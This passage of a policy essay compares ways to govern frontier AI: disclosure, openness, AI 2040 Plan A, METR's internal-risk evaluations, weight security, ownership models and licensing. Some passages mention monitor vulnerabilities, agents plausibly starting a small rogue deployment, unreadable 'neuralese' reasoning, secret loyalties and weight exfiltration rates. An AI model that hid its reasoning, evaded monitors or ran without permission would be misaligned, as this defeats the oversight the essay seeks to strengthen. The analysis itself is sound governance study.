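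Thierer accepts some rules for the market, since he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to state ownership. But he counts licensing and lengthy reviews among the harms of government control. His warning that regulators can come to protect the firms they oversee would apply to an AI licensing agency even if the state owned no shares in any developer.

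## What to keep secret and what to disclose

A developer can decide separately whether to disclose each kind of information, and to whom. It can guard its model weights closely and still publish an account of every accident its models cause, or it can let anyone download the weights while revealing little about how it trained them.

The table shows one reasonable set of choices, assuming that auditors and officials can keep secrets and that no agreement entitles rivals to more information.

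| Information | Public | Auditors | Own government | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use of the model, but no copy | Supervised tests on the developer's computers | Supervised tests on the developer's computers | Same as the public |
| Training methods | A general description | Everything | Whatever it needs to enforce its rules | Same as the public |
| Capability results | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, without instructions | Everything, including results for unreleased models | Everything, promptly | Same as the public |
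| Safety incidents | A full account once the developer has fixed the flaw | Everything | A report at once | An early warning if their models may share the flaw |
| Alignment research | Most of it | Everything | Everything | Same as the public |
| Rules a developer trains a model to follow | The full text | The text and the training records | The text, and the records on request | Same as the public |

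A model's weights are the most dangerous thing to release. Releasing them lets researchers study how the model works and gives small firms a model they could never afford to train. But criminals can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing training methods mostly helps rivals, who may be less careful. Nobody can withdraw a published method either, though it loses value as better ones replace it.

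Disclosing capability results gives governments and likely victims time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that a new model could attack. Rivals can also use the results to see how far behind they are, and thieves can use them to decide which model is worth stealing. A developer can't take the results back, but they matter less once stronger models appear.

Incident reports mainly help other developers whose models have the same weakness. Attackers could exploit the details until the developer fixes the flaw. This risk justifies a short delay before telling the public, but none before telling the government. Once the flaw is fixed, publishing the details does little harm, even though it can't be undone.

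Alignment research helps anyone who wants an AI system to follow instructions, including a dictator, and it cannot be withdrawn once published. Publishing a model's rules lets people see whose interests the model is supposed to serve, but it also helps those looking for loopholes. The developer can close a loophole by rewriting the rules, so mistakes in publishing rules are easier to correct than mistakes in publishing alignment research.

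### Bostrom on openness

Much of this debate began with Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that openness has many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratories of the time could have been more open, for example by installing webcams so that outsiders could listen to management meetings.

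Bostrom asked how openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to make AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom worried mainly that publishing code and scientific ideas would bring competitors closer together near the end of a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place. A mechanism that made the system run a hundred times slower would create the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

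Openness also lets outsiders help with safety. They can improve a system's abilities too, but Bostrom gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get clearer feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Safety also benefits everyone, which makes outsiders and their funders more willing to work on it than on abilities.

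The effects of openness on power are harder to predict. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but it could also let a small group win the race by adding one last idea to what everyone already knows. Openness about capabilities makes it easier for a state to take over AI development, since officials can see when to step in, but sharing code makes this harder because the work spreads across many organisations and countries.

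Bostrom reached a separate verdict on each kind of openness:

- Sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else.
- Openness about goals and governance was generally welcome, because it could build trust between competitors.
- Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race.
- Openness about code and science was less risky while advanced AI was still far away, because the ideas would probably have spread by the end of the race anyway.

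A developer could therefore start open and close later. But if it keeps that option, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) cited an early version of Bostrom's paper and likewise asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

AGI may now be close, so Bostrom's case for publishing code early no longer clearly applies to frontier developers' newest methods. The case for sharing safety techniques doesn't depend on how close AGI is.

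### Publishing only the safety work

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar division for governments. It predicts that states will take over AGI development and recommends that they publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment but keep their capability work private. An independent authority would decide what counts as alignment, and third parties would have to reproduce the results before a state could deploy its system.

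The essay argues that alignment methods don't help a country win a war or train bigger models. Publishing them would therefore give away almost no advantage and would make every rival less likely to lose control of its AI.

Many methods, however, improve both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful. The essay acknowledges this overlap and suggests removing details that would help capability work or, where that is impossible, accepting a small strategic loss. This contradicts its claim that publication "costs nothing strategically", though a small loss may well be worth accepting.

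How easily a state can disclose safety research without revealing how to build stronger models depends on the kind of work. A report that a model deceived its testers doesn't show a rival how to build a stronger one. Publishing a safety test is more of a problem, because a developer can then train a model to pass it without making the model any safer. Training methods are the hardest case, because the details a state would remove may be the ones others need to reproduce the result. A member of the AI Futures Project, which wants to slow progress in algorithms, thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress.

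Reliability is also a strategic advantage. An army is unlikely to give an important task to a system that might disobey, so better alignment methods would let rivals use AI more widely against each other. The essay expresses the hope that openness will make AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. Publishing a model's rules and training records would do more toward that than publishing alignment methods, because a method that makes a model obey its owner works for dictators too.

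Sharing safety work doesn't slow a race. In Gan's model, labs even speed up when safety research becomes more productive. But most of the safety benefit remains, so governments have good reason to publish safety work that reveals little about capabilities.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would open up capability research as well. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, named "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

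Companies would still own their data centres, but they would do frontier research only at sites that both governments monitored. Each site would keep the weights and some of the training data in a sealed database that no human could look inside, not even the developer's researchers. Another database would hold the code, prompts and written reasoning of the models. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the site would enter a public record. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the sites and run experiments on unfinished models.

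Each site would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to make model weights harder to smuggle out. Even a thief using the whole connection would need about 116 days to extract a 10-terabyte model. A one-terabyte model would take less than 12 days, so the limit could only be one defence among several. The weights would also have to be sent in bulk to the data centres that serve customers, and that route would need separate protection.

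According to the plan, this openness would change what companies want to discover. Many models currently reason in readable text, which helps people check what the models are doing. A company might gain an advantage by switching to "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read. If rivals could copy the method at once, the company would give up some safety without gaining a lead.

Openness would also help outsiders detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve whoever trained the model. And it would make rules easier to enforce. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, argues that outsiders could see for themselves whether a company was following a rule. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to point out violations.

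The project also considered more secretive arrangements. In one, researchers and auditors would work inside a secure area and release only edited reports. In a stricter one, nobody inside could leave or communicate with the outside. The authors, who stress that they aren't security experts, guess very roughly that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent with edited reports and 14 per cent if nobody could leave. If they are right, releasing only edited reports would give up most public scrutiny to keep an extra fifth of the progress secret.

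They also admit that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could no longer hide the results. Planned Obsolescence calls the proposal "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. If the two governments stopped enforcing limits on speed, Bostrom's worry about closer competition would apply in full, because their developers would all have the same algorithms by then.

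People who can see a discovery also have to agree on what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses the plan's example of a Chinese company that gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice, and an urgent debate begins. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute, short of the two countries destroying each other's AI infrastructure.

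### Could open research spread a dangerous algorithm?

The plan relies heavily on controlling large data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this might not prevent extinction, because researchers could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly expects that once the methods behind a new kind of AI are known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could use them to train superintelligence.

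The commenter would allow only vetted researchers to learn advanced methods and would make it a serious crime to spread them. Chinese officials and scientists would work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. This would slow research considerably, as intended. The commenter's example of what to prevent was Google's publication of the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models.

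The commenter expected Kokotajlo to reply that American secrecy would lead China to invest more in its own research, and agreed that avoiding this was worth a lot. One of the plan's authors instead answered that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI and developers' safety cases. The author was still open to stricter limits if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

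Another participant noted that if the two governments had officials in each other's laboratories, both would learn about an efficient algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could be sure the other had not. The original commenter, who saw delay as the main benefit of secrecy, replied that this would still be better than letting everyone have the algorithm, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent even then.

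The plan is also meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Its authors hope that companies will invest less in algorithms they can't keep private, and that most progress will come from adding computing power. The loss of secrecy may be a weak deterrent, since researchers also publish to build a reputation. According to a participant in the discussion, Romeo, one of the plan's authors, conceded on a podcast that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation.

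The dispute depends mainly on whether a small group could use such an algorithm. A commenter who sided with the plan estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, most published discoveries would be of little use to someone with only a few chips. But another commenter warned that new techniques might improve models whose weights people have already downloaded, avoiding much of the cost of training.

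Mistakes would also be permanent, because nobody can make a published algorithm secret again. Governments could lower this risk by giving auditors from both countries time to check each new method before its release. But the developer would have a head start during the review, which would restore some of the incentive to race.

### What outside evaluators see today

Current practice is much more closed. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of how AI agents inside companies might escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information, such as how they used those models themselves. This let METR examine risks inside the companies without waiting for a public release.

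Planned Obsolescence, written by a METR researcher who helped run this process, describes how restrictive it was. Evaluators had to work out in advance what argument they wanted to make about risk, then write a questionnaire to support it. Each question had to relate obviously to the danger of AI acting against its developers' intentions. Evaluators could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. The researcher's friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

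Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers, and each company could decide which of its information to redact. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many considerations it had not thought of.

In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. He was the only person at METR with access, and had to avoid revealing how the work was going, even in meetings with his manager. METR reported in March 2026 that he had discovered several new vulnerabilities, but he could not ask his colleagues whether he had missed something.

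Outside evaluators also have to trust much of what companies tell them. After a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR said it had to assume that Anthropic made many of its claims in good faith. Its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

Even this limited access revealed facts that the public could not otherwise have learned. All four companies stated that their models did not use neuralese. METR also concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR published these findings without giving anyone a way to copy a model.

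### Protecting weights without hiding risks

Companies do have good reason to guard some information, because careless disclosure could help someone steal a model. RAND's 2024 study of weight security defines five levels of protection by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies.
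5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

The higher levels require a developer to keep the weights on only a few machines, limit who can access them, watch for disloyal staff and have outside experts try to break in. The developer must also protect the weights while the model is running, not just in storage. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would probably require help from national security agencies.

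Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a thief has to move a very large file, which guards can look for. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it. This is why Plan A would seal off the weights but publish the research.

These protections require a developer to keep some things secret, such as the layout of its network, unrepaired flaws and any instructions for making weapons that testers obtained from a model. They don't require it to hide what its models can do or what has gone wrong. News of a remarkable ability may attract thieves, which is a reason to strengthen security before training the model. But hiding the ability would leave the public unprepared, and a skilled intelligence agency might discover it anyway.

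A company can also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. If it alone decides what an evaluator must leave out, readers can't tell whether an omission protects the model weights or the company's reputation. An independent official with the power to overrule those decisions could reduce the problem without making the sensitive details public.

### Protecting staff who report dangers

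Employees may know about a danger that no auditor thought to ask about. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* points out that the public learned about the National Security Agency's mass surveillance only through leaks, and argues that the law must require transparency because agencies won't volunteer it.

Private employers can make speaking out expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing his shares. After the press reported on such agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

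California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection from punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might have to rely on general employment law.

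Staff in a secret state project would have fewer places to take their concerns. American intelligence employees can report urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but they can go to prison for giving classified information to the press. An AI project would therefore need people outside its chain of command who had the clearance and technical knowledge to judge a warning. Szilard's 1945 petition about the atomic bomb went up through the Manhattan Project's chain of command and never reached President Truman.

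Some warnings will be mistaken, so the recipient should investigate before making them public. The law can still protect an employee who had reasonable grounds for concern. A trusted channel might also prevent leaks that would do more harm, because staff who can safely report a danger through it have less reason to go to a newspaper or a foreign government.

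## Who could own and run advanced AI development

A warning from staff or auditors is useful only if it reaches someone with the power to act, and who that is depends on who owns and runs the project. Proposals range from a government that owns every frontier developer to private companies with shareholders all over the world. The table begins with the form that gives a single government the most control.

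| Form | Who owns it | Who can stop it | Who sees inside | Who shares the gains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised firms | One state | Its government | Officials, and anyone they admit | That state | Rulers use AI against their opponents |
| Central state project | One state, perhaps with firms as contractors | A board, the president and, briefly, any technical employee | The board, auditors and senior officials | Mainly that state | Leaders ignore the safeguards |
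| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The United States; allies can only leave | Partners, as far as Washington allows | Partners, with the United States first | Washington drops its partners once it has AGI |
| CERN for AI | Member states | Member states together | Staff from every member state | Member states | Spies steal the models, or rival projects overtake it |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and investors, with an American majority | The American majority, or founders with kill switches | Member governments | Shareholders and cooperative outsiders | The host seizes the data centres |
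| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company or the host government | Regulators and, to a lesser degree, shareholders | Shareholders and tax authorities | The host seizes the company, or profit outweighs caution |

### Nationalisation

In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave in the hands of oligarchs. The month before, a senior Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Many people suspect that such warnings are meant to inflate share prices. Part of Ackerman's case is that most people can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the companies are building something lethal or committing fraud.

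Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, which would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But Anthropic did help write the limit that would bind it.

State ownership would give the government control over the companies, but it would not by itself let the public see inside.

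Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said earlier in 2026 that it had long seemed to him that AGI "might be better" as a government project, though he added that this did not look very likely on the current path. Futurism reported the remark during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense that had revived talk of nationalisation. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had warned that firms would provoke nationalisation if they threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. A government that took over the laboratories for the reasons Karp gave would want better weapons and political control, and might not slow development.

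In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought nationalisation very unlikely. The government would have to pay the market price, trillions of dollars, or expropriate owners who would fight back in court and in politics. Technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, so a seizure might also damage the whole stock market. Belfield added that the US government had shown little interest in large nationalisations for decades, though its special stake in U.S. Steel suggests that attitudes may be changing.

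### A central project with seven safety features

A government can direct development without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a central American project:

1. Information escalation requires technical teams to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. A panel from outside the chain of command would rule on staff objections, and a stand-in could present an objection so that its author stayed anonymous.
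2. Pause protocols let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through one contact person, who has no dealings with the model, so that it can't manipulate them. Longer pauses need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. The project would need a safety case and a supermajority of the board before it began training a model, moved to the later stages of training, used the model internally or gave it more permissions.
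3. Board oversight leaves decisions about technical safety to civilian experts. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The Department of Energy can reject that board's advice, but the AI board's decisions would be binding.
4. Audit and risk monitoring are separate jobs. Auditors check that staff follow the safety rules and that the rules work. Another team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but has no say in which risks to accept, because that could bias its estimates.
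5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of model weights or a coup inside the project. It stays apart from the teams building AGI, which could win support for going faster by exaggerating what rivals have achieved.
6. A verification project at a national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Its work is less sensitive, so foreign scientists could take part.
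7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up.

The project could apply one set of safety thresholds without worrying that a less careful American firm would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed its own rules would probably have to pause, and a government that had created it to beat China would find that hard to accept.

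These features protect better against accidents than against misuse by the project's owner, and Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as largely a separate problem. A president who chooses the board can favour compliant candidates. The board also judges only a model's technical safety, not how the government uses it. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly could pass every checkpoint and then help that owner seize power.

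### A partnership with allies and companies

Belfield would share the project with allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and with the leading AI and chip companies. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and allies fall into tiers that reflect how much they pay, what technology they receive and how soon they get their aircraft. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

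The partners would begin with a pilot. They would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. No law would stop private developers from training frontier models, but without those chips they would have to join the partnership or train smaller models.

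The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. Belfield still expects the partnership to be safer than a national project, because allies and investors would demand evidence before they supported a risky step. It might also alarm China less, since having so many partners would make it hard for a president to plan a surprise attack in secret. Belfield rates the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy and safety, but below a national project on security and last on feasibility.

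The allies' main protection is that they could leave and withdraw their resources, including Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. That threat is powerful while the project still needs them, but it would be much weaker once AGI was running in American data centres. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

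### CERN and Intelsat as models

Multinational bodies would give other governments a vote. CERN's members share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone, and CERN has built progressively larger machines. A CERN for AI could do the same with computing clusters, and other great powers might find it fairer than an American project.

However, CERN studies particle physics, which has few military uses. Belfield considers a joint AI project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an organisation with staff from all over the world could protect its models from theft. A CERN for AI would also end the race only if its members gave up their own projects.

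Intelsat was an organisation of governments that built a global satellite network. Each member's votes depended largely on how much it invested in the system and used it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adapts this design. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that cooperate, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale.

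The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give a model or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. The United States might be able to reach two thirds of the votes alone, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, unless the treaty fixed its share of votes at 52 per cent.

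Allies would also have physical protection that Belfield's partnership does not specify. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for Washington to take over once AGI existed. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a data centre at the right moment might get a usable copy.

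Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive shares in it, cheap but restricted access to its models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused to stop.

Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI closer, which Forethought would accept in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses. The trade-off works only if members use the lead to pause and China doesn't respond by speeding up.

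### Open Global Investment

Under Open Global Investment, private companies would continue to develop AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy their shares, and the host government would regulate the companies. Even a rival state might hold up to 20 per cent of a company. Bostrom hopes that Chinese investors with a stake in an American company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

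A share of the profits need not bring an equal share of control. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders would receive some of class C. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative, and would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. But with these numbers, if founders held 1 per cent of the shares as class C and the public held the rest as class A, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

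Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. The comparison uses the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and today's AI companies probably have a narrower group of owners than the stock market as a whole.

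Either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous model. The company could refuse to build it, and the government could ban it, or halt work on stronger models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom sees this double veto as an advantage over a state project. Because laws change slowly, he suggests that the government could also place officials inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously.

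In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would reinforce the promise with treaties and by keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending their approval. No single country could shut the company down, but a group of them could if the American government tried to seize it.

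Critics object that the model would hand vast wealth and influence to founders and early investors, some of whom made the world more dangerous by starting the race. Defenders reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that a government could tax gains above, say, a trillion dollars at a higher rate without confiscating everything. The tax would leave their voting power as shareholders unchanged. To reduce that too, a government would have to dilute the founders' shares, which the founders would probably resist.

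The model also depends on the host state restraining itself when it has most to gain from breaking its word. Washington could respect every shareholder's rights and still ban exports of the best AI systems, leaving foreign investors with dividends but no access to the technology. Bostrom accepts that this risk might lead China to build its own AGI, but thinks an American state project or a closely held company would give it an even stronger reason to do so.

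Bostrom also answers that rich and powerful shareholders would oppose a seizure. But those shareholders would also lose money if the government paused development. He wants political leaders to be among the investors, and some of those leaders would have to decide whether to order a pause.

Some of the protections also weaken security or oversight. Keeping model weights in several countries makes them harder to seize but easier to steal. Bostrom mentions that companies could list their shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise regulation and disclosure. Outsiders would then see less of what the companies were doing.

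### One project or several

Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one AGI company or several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the answer very unclear but tentatively favors several.

A merger would end the race between Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow firms that stay separate. Rivalry also has some advantages, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models and may lead them to publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors.

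Merging American AI projects could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and allow more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop development.

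A single project would be easier to secure in some ways because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier. Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

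On balance, Forethought opposes a merger, mainly because it could concentrate power. Competing firms have to sell good models to keep up with each other, whereas a monopoly could reserve its best ones for a small group. A merger would also leave fewer outside experts able to discover that a model was secretly loyal to its makers. A government could reduce the problem by letting many companies adapt and sell the merged project's models. But it could later reverse that policy, while competing firms have to keep selling to survive.

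Two points in favour of a single project may deserve more weight than Forethought gives them. Each additional project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. Bureaucracy might also slow a merged project, which is a disadvantage in a race but would leave more time for safety work.

Forethought's 2026 note tentatively prefers an international monopoly to regulated private firms. This departs less from the 2024 analysis than it seems to, because the main concern in 2024 was a project tied closely to one government, and the 2026 design would divide power among several. The note still lists concentration of power among the main reasons for doubt.

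The choice therefore depends partly on whether loss of control or a seizure of power is the greater danger, and partly on how well governments can slow down several firms at once. If they can do it well, separate firms would offer much of the safety of a merger without giving one organisation so much power. But Belfield notes that only four or five technology giants and their partners could afford to work at the frontier in 2024, and that rising costs might reduce that number.

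### What today's firms could become

Open Global Investment with several companies is closest to current arrangements. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta already traded publicly, though a few people held the controlling stakes, and large investors from friendly countries could probably buy into the private laboratories. Those arrangements mainly lacked voting power for outside investors and guarantees against seizure. A version with one company would be a much bigger change. The government might have to refuse licences to every other developer, or waive antitrust law and help the chosen company buy its competitors.

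Private firms could carry on as before when Belfield's partnership began its pilot, but not once the partnership started to take the best chips away from them.

A president might be able to start a central state project abruptly under the Defense Production Act, but only Congress could give the safety board binding authority or extend the laws that protect whistleblowers. The project could therefore be training models before its most important safeguards existed.

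To nationalise AI development, a government would have to buy or seize private assets on a scale with little recent precedent. A CERN or Intelsat for AGI would need a treaty under which countries gave up their own frontier projects. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to agree to this if they believe AI is about to start improving itself very rapidly, and has drafted treaty terms in case political opinion changes suddenly. Waiting until then could be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a project would need $10 trillion for a run ten times larger.

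Bostrom suggests starting with a company under ordinary corporate law and adding a treaty later. This would be quicker than starting with a treaty, but by the time a treaty was proposed, the company might have a long lead and many influential shareholders, who would have little reason to accept one that reduced their control.

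## Audits, licences and limits on speed for private developers

Governments can leave AI companies in private hands and still restrict what they do. The mildest rules only require a company to disclose how it develops its models. Stronger ones let an outsider block a release or limit the pace of development.

| Tool | What the developer provides | Who decides | What follows from failure | How to comply in form only |
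|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Safety policies, risk reports and incident reports | The developer, which writes them | Usually a fine | Write vaguely and redact heavily |
| Outside audit | Records and interviews | An auditor, often one the developer hires | The developer has to fix the fault | Adopt a weak policy that is easy to follow |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous access to internal models, records and staff | The evaluators, who can report but not give orders | Bad publicity, or action by a regulator | Keep important projects out of their reach |
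| Licence | The model, before release | A regulator | No release, or a recall | Train the model to pass the tests |
| Safety case with a risk cap | An argument that the risk is below a set limit | Assessors estimate the risk, and the government sets the cap | The developer waits until the risk falls | Choose lenient assessors |
| Speed limit | Records of how it uses its computing power | A legislature or regulator | Fines, or an order to stop | Label capability research as safety work |

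### What a company can keep from its auditors

Disclosure is the easiest duty to introduce, because the leading companies already publish safety policies and reports. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require these documents and a yearly independent audit. Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that each developer would write its own policy, report on how it assessed its models, and decide what to leave out of the report. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its policy, but not whether the report was complete. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass every audit. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone else settle disputes over what they may withhold.

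Vague definitions cause similar trouble. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it wrote for itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi sees this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a company can be fined for breaking promises in a legal filing but not for breaking a voluntary policy. Even so, the law may cover only part of what a company considers necessary for safety.

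Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but are not employed by it, could find things that a yearly audit would miss. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to them in September 2026. Under the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), outside teams from organisations such as METR get continuous access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI promised to do the same. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

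By November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that AI companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also have less power than the bank supervisors they are compared to. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas a company that admits METR voluntarily can also ask it to leave. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would remove that option.

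### Who can block a release

OpenAI's proposal would make developers submit their most capable models to a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan notes that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staff and equipment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed something closer to a licence, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. The government could stop the release of a model that failed its tests, or withdraw one already on sale.

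Any licensing agency would struggle to keep up with AI development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. If an agency has too few staff, a review deadline would let some models through untested, but without a deadline, its veto would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. A licence that covers only release also leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally, including to build its next model.

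A cap on risk puts the burden of proof on the developer. The company submits a safety case, outside assessors estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the company waits if the estimate exceeds the cap. The AI Futures Project's guess of a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe is based on this system.

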